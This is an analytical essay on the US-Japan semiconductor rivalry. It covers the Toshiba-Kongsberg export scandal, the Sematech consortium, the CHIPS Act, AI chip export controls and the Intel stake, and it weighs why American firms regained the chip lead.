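Lawyers whom Toshiba hired to investigate told the Christian Science Monitor that the sales were deliberate and that Toshiba Machine's top managers had approved them. Employees had disguised the machines and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet order in the 1970s and then watched a rival profit. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed the orders. Many European engineers also thought COCOM's rules existed mainly to protect American industry.

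A Japanese man who had taken part in the sale reported it to COCOM in December 1985. Japan's government denied the allegation when American officials first raised it in 1986, and again in December of that year. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987 and admitted violations. Japan had also admitted violations by July, after the story reached the American press.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

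Some people in Washington claimed that the new propellers had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level, and that detecting the submarines again would require $30 billion of new equipment. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the Reagan administration also linked the machines to the Soviet programme to quiet submarines, but said the problem extended beyond the two firms. There was very good evidence that the sales took place, but much weaker evidence of their effect on the submarines.

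Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba's lawyers said that its employees had seen machines from the French company Forest Line in the Soviet Union in 1983. Toshiba had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but the Norwegian police had less reason to. Toshiba's machines may have cut propellers for aircraft carriers, while French five-axis machines with Kongsberg controls probably cut those for submarines.

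The Soviet navy had been quieting its submarines in other ways. In March 1987 Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who ran submarine warfare for the US Navy, said the newest Soviet classes had design changes that reduced noise from their machinery and from water passing over the hull. He later called the recent Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". American officials believed that the Soviet effort had started because John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed how easily Americans could hear Soviet submarines. The machines that Western companies sold probably helped, but nobody showed publicly how much, and Toshiba's may have contributed little or nothing.

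*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal by an analyst who worked on the affair, describes how officials used the intelligence. Defence officials leaked it while arguing for more money for submarines. Members of Congress used it against Japan, with which the United States had a large trade deficit. In August 1987 the CIA told officials of "strong—but not conclusive" evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had itself been passing chip technology to Eastern Europe since 1979. Japan denied it, and many in the administration preferred to believe Toshiba. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced. The analyst is defending their own work, but also reports criticism of the CIA's case, which makes the account more believable.

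### The sanctions

In the summer of 1987 members of Congress wanted to ban all Toshiba products, including televisions and computers, for two to five years, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The administration argued that a ban would look like an attack on Japan and that working with allies to strengthen COCOM would do more good. Congress settled on much narrower sanctions in the 1988 Act, and Reagan imposed them for three years from 28 December with *Executive Order 12661* (1988).

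| Company | Sales to the US government | Imports into the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading Company | Banned | Banned |
| Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Banned | Allowed |

Toshiba could therefore keep selling laptops and televisions to American shoppers. Congress also exempted spare parts, contracts signed before 30 June 1987, and components that American products needed. It probably added the last exemption because American manufacturers already relied so much on Toshiba's parts.

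For later violations that seriously harmed Western security, Congress required sanctions of two to five years, which also covered the violator's parent company and subsidiaries. A parent could avoid the sanctions if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its government had effective export controls. This gave allied governments a strong reason to improve their controls, and Japan had already revised its own in 1987.

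The same Act loosened controls on American exporters. Officials could no longer restrict a product just because it contained controlled parts, as long as the parts were essential to it, normally came with it and made up no more than 25 percent of its value. Congress also pressed the Commerce Department to stop requiring licences for goods that communist countries could get elsewhere. Exporters had campaigned for such changes. The magazine Multinational Monitor (1987) thought the Toshiba scandal had weakened their campaign, but Congress still loosened the controls.

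The United States had export controls because of the Cold War, so it is hard to tell from the Toshiba affair what effect fear of Japan had. Trade rivalry helps explain the anger, since several European countries had sold similar machines, yet Congress named only Toshiba and Kongsberg. But Kongsberg received the same punishment as Toshiba, and its home country, Norway, was not an economic rival. Congress may have singled out the two firms simply because officials had documented and leaked their case.

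### The fear of dependence

Both disputes added to worries that the United States could no longer arm itself without Japan. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board warned in 1987 that the military might soon depend on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips. Michael Smith, the deputy trade representative, had argued during the Fairchild dispute that a country unable to make its own chips could not be a world power.

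In 1989 Akio Morita, the chairman of Sony, and Shintaro Ishihara, a nationalist politician in the governing party, published *The Japan That Can Say No*, which appeared to confirm the worry. Morita mostly criticised American managers for thinking only of the next few months. Ishihara claimed that American nuclear missiles could not hit their targets without Japanese chips, and that Japan could change the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. An unauthorised English translation circulated in Washington, where supporters of a tougher policy cited it as proof of Japan's intentions. Morita distanced himself from the book and kept his chapters out of the official English edition of 1991.

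Ishihara was right that Japanese firms dominated the market for advanced memory chips, but his threat was much less plausible. He did not speak for the government, and Japan relied on American troops for its defence and on American customers for much of its income. American companies such as Texas Instruments, Micron and IBM also still made DRAMs, though they would have needed time to replace Japan's output. Dependence can be dangerous even if the supplier is friendly today, which is the best argument for keeping some production at home. It is a weaker argument for American ownership of every producer, since Fairchild's factories would have stayed in the United States under Fujitsu.

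### Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The first limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later officials extended the limits to those chips. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading toolmakers are based, restricted their own exports. Japanese officials, who had once denied that Toshiba had sold to the Soviet Union, were now helping to enforce American controls on China.

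The second Trump administration first tightened export controls on chips and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In May it dropped a Biden rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries. In July it promised to grant the H20 licences, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 percent. In January 2026 officials began to consider applications for such sales case by case. The administration treated security controls partly as a source of income and as something to trade in negotiations with China.

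These rules covered shipments of chips, but a company can train a model on chips it does not own. Suppose a training run takes a million chip-days. A Chinese company can finish it in 100 days with 10,000 chips, whether the chips are in Shanghai or Malaysia. If the company can only get chips a quarter as fast, it needs 40,000 to finish on time, and probably more, because larger groups of chips lose more time exchanging data. The export ban forces the company to use these extra chips only if it cannot rent fast ones abroad.

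In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Operators now need a licence to use advanced American chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though usually not for American-owned customers there. These details come from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, which gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect.

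As in 1987, a scandal came just before the rule. The week before, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, that investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China. Members of Congress had wanted such a rule since at least 2025, and the House had passed a bill for it, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea for it. Trump left for Asia on the day of the rule and was to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, during the trip.

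Congress passed Exon-Florio to keep American suppliers under American control, not to stop Japan from making chips. The current chip controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI, which is closer to what COCOM did to the Soviet Union, though the Soviet Union, unlike China, was never a large market for American chipmakers. Keeping Fujitsu out cost Schlumberger some money and let National buy Fairchild at a bargain price, whereas the current controls take sales away from Nvidia, the most important American company in the industry. They are therefore stronger evidence than Exon-Florio that fear of a rival can lead a government to restrict its own firms.

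Official opinion has also changed. In 1987 the Treasury and the National Security Council opposed blocking Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild, but BIS stated that the same two bodies had directed and written the rule of November 2026.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026, but it might have been level without the controls. Its developers may also have trained it partly on rented or smuggled chips, in which case the gap is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do.

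Supporters of selling some chips to China make an argument similar to Ishihara's. They say that a rival that depends on American chips is easier to control, and that a complete ban would push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The argument was public, and within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

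## The Sematech research consortium

The chip agreement with Japan made computer makers pay for Washington's help to the chip industry. In December 1987, Congress began funding such help directly through a research consortium called Sematech, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Fourteen American companies shared the cost with the Pentagon, and the federal share eventually reached $848 million.

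Sematech is the chip rivalry's best test of whether perceived decline leads to industrial policy, because Washington did not offer the same help to everyone. In 1988 Congress authorised the Advanced Technology Program, a general subsidy for commercial technology. The Commerce Department's standards institute asked for $20 million to start the program and got nothing that year, while Sematech got $100 million.

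### The Defense Science Board's report

In December 1985, during the worst slump the chip industry had known, a Pentagon official asked the Defense Science Board what the industry's troubles meant for weapons. The board chose twelve people from government, universities and defence companies, some of which made chips. Their report, *Defense Semiconductor Dependency*, came out in February 1987. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), the first of its several reviews of Sematech, the group compared 25 chip products and manufacturing processes and judged that Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the two were about level in 8.

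The board called dependence on foreign suppliers for the best chips an "unacceptable situation". Its main recommendation was a consortium of industry and government to improve American chip manufacturing. In September 1986, five months before the board reported, the Semiconductor Industry Association had set up a task force to plan one, so the board was giving a military reason for a commercial project.

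A former Commerce Department official told GAO that only national security could justify federal money for a private research consortium, and that only the Pentagon had enough money to spare. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* (March 1987), McCarten agreed with the board that relying on foreign electronics was dangerous but thought the Pentagon was the wrong agency to lead the effort. He put the cost of the board's proposals, including the consortium, at $2 billion over five years.

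### What the Congressional Budget Office expected

That September Webre, of the Congressional Budget Office, assessed the plan for Congress. The companies were proposing to spend $1.5 billion over six years, with about $600 million coming from the federal government. Webre made no recommendation, as the office's rules required, but he thought the case for subsidizing the chip industry might be as good as the case for subsidizing any other.

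He found a gap in American research on manufacturing ordinary chips. Federal agencies already spent $400 million to $500 million a year on semiconductors, far more than Japan's government did. Most of that money went to military needs, such as chips that could survive a nuclear war, or to materials that would not matter commercially until the next century. Chip companies spent about $2 billion a year on research, but only 10 to 15 percent of that went to manufacturing. Including the $500 million that equipment makers spent, the country spent roughly $750 million a year on better ways of making ordinary chips, and Sematech would increase that by about a third.

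Companies had a reason to neglect manufacturing. A study cited by Webre found that firms that introduced a radically new device kept their market lead in three-quarters of cases, while firms that introduced an improved version of an existing device kept it in only about a third. American companies therefore did better by inventing new chips than by refining old ones. Because competitors could easily copy improvements in manufacturing, the usual economic argument for subsidising research with large spillovers applied.

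Webre also saw several risks. If Sematech's results spread slowly, its members would keep benefits that taxpayers had paid for, and if they spread quickly, Japanese companies would get them too. A shared research plan might also commit the whole industry to a dead end. Companies might lose interest once business improved, as they had with Operation Leapfrog, a similar project that collapsed in the boom of 1983–84. Other struggling industries might expect the same treatment. Webre expected Sematech to improve American manufacturing, but not to win back the market share of the 1970s, and he thought any direct military benefit would be distant and incidental.

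### Members, money and rules

The fourteen members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. Congress authorised the Pentagon to pay up to half of Sematech's budget of about $200 million a year, and expected the funding to last five years.

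Each company paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent, and one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford to join, or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Sematech defended the minimum by saying that every member had one vote on the board, whatever its size.

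Sematech set up its headquarters and a small chip factory in Austin, after Texas offered a site and buildings. About 220 of its roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, usually for up to two years, and took what they learned back to their employers. Sematech could not sell chips, which kept it within the antitrust law of 1984. DARPA oversaw the grant for the Pentagon and insisted on clearer milestones and on spending a fifth of the budget outside Austin, but Sematech's managers told GAO that DARPA never pushed them towards military work. Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but nearly two years later it had not met, because the Pentagon had not nominated its industry members.

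Only American-owned companies could join Sematech. Flamm and Wang report that it turned away NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States. Irwin and Klenow (1996) say in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that it refused Hitachi's American subsidiary that year. Sematech may have refused both. Members could still form their own partnerships with Japanese companies.

### From making chips to improving tools

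At first, Sematech planned to develop a complete method of making chips, prove it in its own factory and pass it to members. It measured progress by the width of the finest lines in a circuit. Narrower lines allow more components in the same space, about five times as many at 0.35 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as at 0.8. Sematech planned to reach 0.8 microns first, match Japan at 0.5 and overtake it at 0.35 by the end of 1992.

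AT&T and IBM each lent Sematech the design and manufacturing process for a memory chip to practise on, and Sematech finished its first chips in March 1989. Two months later it reorganised around projects to improve manufacturing equipment, because its managers had realised that they could not afford everything they had planned and that making chips from start to finish repeated what members already did. The members were also competitors. AT&T regarded its process as its own property, so Sematech could not share the details with the other members, and they would have gained little from Sematech perfecting it.

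Members shared a more urgent problem, their reliance on foreign equipment. Early in 1989 Sematech found that they expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. Most American suppliers of equipment and materials had sales of under $10 million a year and could not afford a clean room, the dust-free factory space where chips are made, to test their machines. Sematech let them use its own. Intel could also buy machines from the same supplier as AMD without showing AMD how it made its chips.

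Irwin and Klenow report that Sematech's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, more than half the budget, in 1991. The biggest effort went into lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto silicon. Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of the world market for lithography equipment by 1991. Sematech spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GCA made a competitive machine but sold too few, and its owner closed it in 1993. The Dutch company ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001.

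The new strategy also made it harder to keep the benefits among members. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling machines developed with Sematech's help to non-members. Suppliers complained that they needed customers everywhere to survive, and in 1991 Sematech replaced the restriction with a right for members to order first. Rockwell pointed out to GAO the paradox that suppliers could then sell the same machines to Japanese chipmakers. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They objected that Sematech had turned from developing better manufacturing methods to giving money to equipment companies.

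### What auditors and members reported

GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review published in July, put Sematech's spending through the end of that year at $990 million. About $371 million of this was for research outside Austin, and $349 million was for building and running Sematech's facilities. The consortium was on schedule to make 0.35-micron chips with only American equipment by the end of the year. But Sematech and several of its members thought this would bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, whereas Sematech had originally promised to put it ahead.

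The best evidence that Sematech helped concerns its suppliers. Motorola fitted out a new factory with almost 80 percent American equipment after first expecting to buy most of it abroad, and Intel planned to move $150 million of purchases to American suppliers. Both companies had reason to praise a programme whose federal money they wanted to keep, but they were describing their own purchasing.

The evidence on manufacturing is weaker. VLSI Research, a market research firm, credited Sematech with narrowing Japan's advantage in yield, the percentage of chips on each wafer that work. American companies averaged 60 percent in 1986 and 84 percent in 1991, while Japanese companies went from 75 to 93. But the gap was widest in 1987, at 19 points, and had shrunk to 14 in 1988, before Sematech had made any chips. Half of the narrowing between 1987 and 1991 therefore came too early for Sematech's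 factory to have caused it.

Members disagreed about whether the money was well spent. Of the thirteen that answered GAO, six said they were at least breaking even, and two more, AT&T and Texas Instruments, said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and the remaining three gave no overall verdict. Irwin and Klenow cite a report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for contributions of about $17 million a year.

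In another report that September, *Federal Research* (1992), GAO drew lessons from Sematech. It concluded that such a consortium can improve an industry's technology while spending public money properly, and credited the close involvement of senior executives. It also thought that Sematech's mission was too big for its budget, and that Sematech should have looked harder at the decline of American equipment makers before it began. Earlier that year, GAO had noted that at least two members had included part of their Sematech dues in claims for reimbursement. If the government paid those claims, its true share of Sematech's funding was more than half.

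### Did members do more research or less?

Irwin and Klenow, who had earlier measured learning in chip factories, studied how the subsidy affected members' own research. They considered two reasons why companies might want a consortium. Under their commitment hypothesis, companies use it to commit themselves to research with large spillovers, so total spending should rise. Under their sharing hypothesis, companies use it to avoid duplicating experiments, so spending should fall.

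Irwin and Klenow collected accounts for 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's fourteen members. The members spent 10.5 percent of their sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. Spending by the other companies rose much more, from 7.4 percent to 11.3 percent. Some of that difference could have come from new companies entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and the state of the industry that year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. The members in their sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, which makes the reduction about $300 million a year.

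They took this as support for the sharing hypothesis. Their results for investment and productivity were too imprecise to show whether Sematech had any effect. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other companies, far more than the research savings could explain, so something else was probably helping them.

Flamm and Wang obtained much of the data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets, and that one estimate was a hundred times too large. After correction, the result depended on how much weight large companies received. Giving them more weight produced a fall in research of 1.53 percent of sales, close to the original estimate. Weighting all companies equally produced a fall of 0.01 percent, effectively zero.

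The comparison was also shaky. Only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, as the members did, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but this made the estimates less certain. When they looked only at broad producers, the estimated effect of membership on spending ranged from a rise of 1.2 percent of sales to a fall of 2.3 percent, depending on the weighting. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but that the model behind both studies fitted the industry badly. The $300 million figure is best treated as a rough estimate that may be far off.

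### What a fall in spending would mean

Even if the estimate is right, a fall in research spending could be good or bad news. In a hypothetical case, ten companies each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine. The consortium instead tests it once for $10 million, and the government pays half. The companies learn just as much but spend a total of $5 million instead of $100 million. Of the $95 million they save, $90 million comes from avoiding duplicate tests, and taxpayers cover the other $5 million. The companies would gladly have paid that $5 million themselves to save the rest.

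Irwin and Klenow argued on these grounds that sharing gives no reason for a subsidy. The actual figures suggest that shifting costs to taxpayers explains at most a minor part of the fall in members' research spending. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year, so members could have saved at most that much by replacing their own money with federal money. If their spending fell by $300 million, at least $200 million of that came from ending duplication or doing less research. The members' accounts cannot distinguish between the two. They also cannot show whether other companies spent more because Sematech had given them better tools, which would have made members' spending look low by comparison.

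Flamm and Wang objected that sharing can also lead to more research. Suppose two companies must each spend $30 million on preliminary work and $20 million on a product that earns $45 million. Each would lose $5 million, so neither goes ahead. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a $10 million profit, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $70 million. Flamm and Wang also noted that society can gain more from an invention than its inventor earns, even if nobody copies it, so a subsidy can make sense without spillovers. In their view, neither a rise nor a fall in research spending could settle whether Sematech deserved public money.

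Share prices offer some evidence of who benefited from Sematech. A doctoral study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that the consortium's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had little effect on companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. Shares in some non-members also seemed to rise, which suggests that the benefits spread beyond the consortium.

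### The end of federal money

By 1992 DARPA was planning to cut its support to $80 million in 1993 and then make Sematech compete for money with universities and individual companies. Ten of the twelve remaining members told GAO that they would not, or probably would not, make up the difference. In July 1994 Sematech's board voted to give up federal money altogether, a choice that was partly forced. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an understanding in 1987 that the grants would stop after ten years if Sematech succeeded.

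The last $50 million of federal funding came late in the 1996 fiscal year. In its final report to the Pentagon, SEMATECH (1997) put total contributions at $848 million from the federal government and $863 million from members. It also counted $34.7 billion of tax paid by its members as the government's return on investment. That figure is nearly meaningless, because IBM and the other members would have paid most of that tax without Sematech.

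The members' behaviour afterwards is better evidence. They kept paying for Sematech, and Flamm and Wang report that they paid more than before. They must have thought it was worth the money, although by then foreign companies were helping to fund some of its projects. But if members were willing to pay for Sematech, it may never have needed a subsidy. DARPA thought federal money had been critical at the start, when many experts doubted that rival chipmakers could cooperate at all. That seems plausible, given the collapse of Operation Leapfrog.

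### The CHIPS Act

In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in grants for companies to build chip factories in the United States. That is 46 times the federal cost of Sematech, or roughly 20 times after inflation. The act also provided $11 billion for research and a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a chip factory, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Its sponsors were responding to a chip shortage during the pandemic, China's subsidies and the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. AI was not their main reason, since ChatGPT did not appear until that November, but AI chips have since made the most advanced factories far more important.

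The Act fits the claim that perceived decline leads to industrial policy, and this time the decline was easy to measure. The United States had only a small share of the world's chipmaking capacity, and Taiwan made about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. But officials cared less than before about who owned the factories. Sematech had turned Japanese companies away, while Biden's officials awarded $6.6 billion to Taiwan's TSMC and $4.7 billion to South Korea's Samsung. They wanted chips made in the United States, and foreign companies could do that, in some cases better than American ones.

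The effect of these grants is as hard to judge as Sematech's was. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the Act, so it might have built that one without a grant. It greatly expanded its plans after winning its grant. In March 2025 it promised another $100 billion without any new grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. By late 2026 the administration was relying mainly on tariff threats to bring factories to America. The last annual instalment of the $39 billion was for the fiscal year that ended that September.

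The closest successor to Sematech, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, did not last. Congress used the CHIPS Act to create it as a place for companies and universities to do research together, and Biden's officials chose a nonprofit called Natcast to run it. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick took back Natcast's $7.4 billion, arguing that the Biden administration had set up the nonprofit unlawfully.

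### The Intel stake

The same month, Lutnick's department turned Intel's grants into shares. Intel had lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and was struggling to find outside customers for its factories. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grant money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority control of its factories.

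Supporters reasonably say that taxpayers should own part of what they pay for, but the original grant already gave the government a share of any unexpectedly large profits, and paid Intel only as it met targets for building its factories. The administration dropped both conditions, and Intel got its cash sooner. The public received shares that could rise in value, but lost much of its power to make Intel build anything. The government has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

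The deal also gives the government a conflict of interest that it did not have with Sematech. Federal officials decide which chips companies may export and which imports face tariffs, and these decisions affect Intel's competitors as well as Intel. Sematech included most of the large American chipmakers, so Washington did not have to choose between them. Sematech's riskiest spending was on a few equipment suppliers, and the failure of GCA shows that a bet on one company can fail. The argument for taking that risk with Intel is that it was the only American company that both designed and made advanced processors, so there was no obvious substitute.

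### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science and use them to run experiments. Trump compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and said the country was in a race for dominance in AI. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

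In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in early awards and agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The order gave it 270 days, until August 2026, to show that the system could work on at least one scientific problem. The order provided no new money, so the programme's size depends on what Congress gives the department each year.

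Genesis resembles DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s more than it resembles Sematech. Officials choose the problems, and the companies are partners, without the votes and dues of Sematech's members. American companies already led in AI when Genesis began, so it is weak evidence that decline produces industrial policy and seems better explained by a wish to stay ahead.

| Programme | Federal money | Who receives it | Main conditions | End date |
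|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sematech | $848 million | American-owned chipmakers together, and their suppliers | Members pay at least half; annual plans and audits | Planned for 1992, ended in 1996 |
| CHIPS Act grants | $39 billion | American and foreign companies building in the United States | Construction targets; limits on expansion in China for ten years; profit-sharing on large grants | Last instalment in fiscal year 2026 |
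| CHIPS Act tax credit | 35% of the cost of a factory | Any qualifying chip or equipment maker | Similar limits on expansion in China | Construction must begin by 31 December 2026 |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion | Intel | No spending on dividends or buybacks; building targets dropped | None |
| Genesis Mission | More than $320 million in early awards | National laboratories and their partners | Annual reports to the president | None; ten-year goal |

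An end date gives the government a way to learn whether a subsidy is still needed. Economists could not agree on how Sematech had affected its members' research, even though they had other companies to compare them with. There is no company to compare with Intel. The government could sell its Intel shares and see whether private investors kept paying for the factories, but it has not committed to selling. The deadline for the tax credit may be a better test. If companies keep starting new chip factories in 2027, that would suggest they no longer need the credit, although they might also be building because they fear tariffs.

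## Why the United States regained the lead

American firms overtook Japanese firms in world chip sales in 1992. Japan's share peaked at 46 percent in 1988 and had fallen ten points by 1994, back to its 1983 level, according to Hutcheson's *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*. By 1999 American firms had half the world market, with sales of $102 billion that year, according to *New Challenges for U.S. Semiconductor Industry* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

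People who favour trade pressure credit the 1986 agreement for this recovery, those who favour subsidies credit Sematech, and those who favour open markets credit American start-ups. The dates and market shares limit how much each of these can explain, but they don't settle the argument.

### Microprocessors and personal computers

In 1972 a single DRAM product brought in more than 90 percent of Intel's revenue. In 1985 Intel gave up DRAMs, which were losing money, and concentrated on microprocessors. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and other companies copied IBM's design. The growing amount of software for these machines protected Intel from the kind of price competition that had driven it out of DRAMs.

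Langlois and Steinmueller (*Strategy and Circumstance*, 1999) argue that American firms recovered mostly by using abilities they had built before the Japanese challenge, and only partly by copying Japanese methods. They think luck mattered at least as much as strategy. Luck had also helped Japan earlier. Desktop calculators used nearly half of Japan's integrated circuits in the early 1970s, and Japanese firms made these chips with a low-power technology called CMOS. By 1983–84 CMOS had become the cheapest choice for most chips, and American firms had to catch up.

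The fragmentation of the American industry may also have helped it recover. Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges concluded that it did, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*. In 1989 a commission at MIT had called the industry too fragmented to compete.

The move to microprocessors helped American firms because people bought so many computers. In 1994, 52 percent of the integrated circuits sold commercially went into computers. In a hypothetical example, American firms have 70 percent of a $10 billion processor market and 10 percent of a $10 billion memory market, for an overall share of 40 percent. If processor sales grow to $30 billion and memory sales to $15 billion, the American share rises to 50 percent, even though no customer has switched from a Japanese supplier to an American one.

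Personal computers also used a lot of DRAM, but the boom helped Japan less than one would expect. Negrine and colleagues explain that Japanese firms competed in mainframes, whose buyers wanted chips that would last for many years, while makers of personal computers wanted cheap chips because their products soon went out of date. Japan's consumer electronics also needed DRAMs with a different configuration from those that foreign computer makers used. Micron and the Korean companies made smaller, cheaper chips that suited the personal computer market better.

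### Korea, the yen and Japan's slump

South Korea passed Japan in DRAMs in 1998. Fujitsu left the business in 1999, Hitachi and NEC moved their DRAM divisions into a new company, Elpida, and Toshiba left in 2001, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Korean competition explains much of Japan's decline in memory, but most of these losses came after the United States had regained the lead. Sales lost to Korean firms also lowered Japan's share without raising America's.

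The strong yen made Japanese exports more expensive and cut the profits that firms needed for new factories. But the timing fits this explanation poorly, because the yen rose most steeply between 1985 and 1988, while Japan was still gaining market share. The strong yen also inflated Japanese sales counted in dollars, as it had in 1986, and so hid part of the later decline in Japan's share. The dollar fell from about 128 yen in 1988 to 102 in 1994. At the 1988 rate, Japan's 1994 share would have been about 31 percent instead of 36, assuming that Japanese firms priced everything in yen.

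Japan's slump weakened its chipmakers' greatest advantage, their access to long-term financing. The Tokyo stock market peaked at the end of 1989, crashed in 1990 and did not pass that peak until 2024. Banks cut their lending, and Japanese firms found it harder to pay for new plants just as Korean and Taiwanese firms were spending much more. According to *America's Industrial Resurgence*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, much of the improvement in American industry came from such troubles abroad.

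The slump does not explain why Japan failed to recover later. By 2023 its share of world chip sales was below 10 percent. American companies that only designed chips feared that Japanese manufacturers, which sold chips of their own, would copy their designs. Taiwan's TSMC won their business because its charter barred it from selling its own designs.

American policy probably played a smaller part. Sematech's effects on its members are uncertain, and the price floors of 1986 mainly enriched Japanese firms. The case for the market-access target is stronger, since the foreign share of Japan's chip market rose by about 12 percentage points between 1986 and the end of 1992. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips, so the gain came to about 4 percent of world sales, and American firms got only part of it. The American share of world sales rose from 37 percent in 1988, by Dataquest's count,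 to about half in 1999. Even if the trade agreement caused the entire foreign gain in Japan, it would explain less than a third of that rise.

The United States therefore regained the lead mainly because of microprocessors and the personal computer, while Japan fell behind mainly because of Korean competition and the shortage of money. The US government had little to do with either the computer boom or the Tokyo crash.

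### Ding's case for spreading a technology

The chip industry accounted for only 1.5 percent of American manufacturing output in 1987 and 6.5 percent in 2000, so leading in chips could not by itself make a country the leading economy. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, asks why Japan never overtook the United States in the wider economy, though many people in the 1980s expected it to. By 1991 Japan's total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its combined labour and capital, was within 5 percent of the American level. By 2009 it had fallen to 83 percent of that level.

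Japan did not become the leading economy, even though it dominated DRAMs and American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990. Its experience was close to a perfect test of the theory, held by many scholars, that a country takes the economic lead by dominating new industries and collecting the profits.

Ding's alternative concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving for decades and have uses in most industries. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy gains most, even if another country makes more of the equipment. Spreading it takes decades because firms have to reorganise their work around it. It also requires many competent engineers, who matter more at this stage than a few brilliant inventors.

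Ding's thesis brings together several comparisons from the period when computers spread:

| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly labour productivity growth from services that used computers heavily, 1990–95 | Just over 0.2 points | Just over 0.6 points |
| The same, 1996–2000 | Above 1.2 points | Under 0.2 points |
| Yearly growth in manufacturing labour productivity, 1995–2004 | 6.1% | 3.3% |
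| Separate computer science department at a leading university | Stanford, 1965 | Tokyo, 1991 |
| Software engineers with a graduate degree, 2007 | About 20% | 10% |

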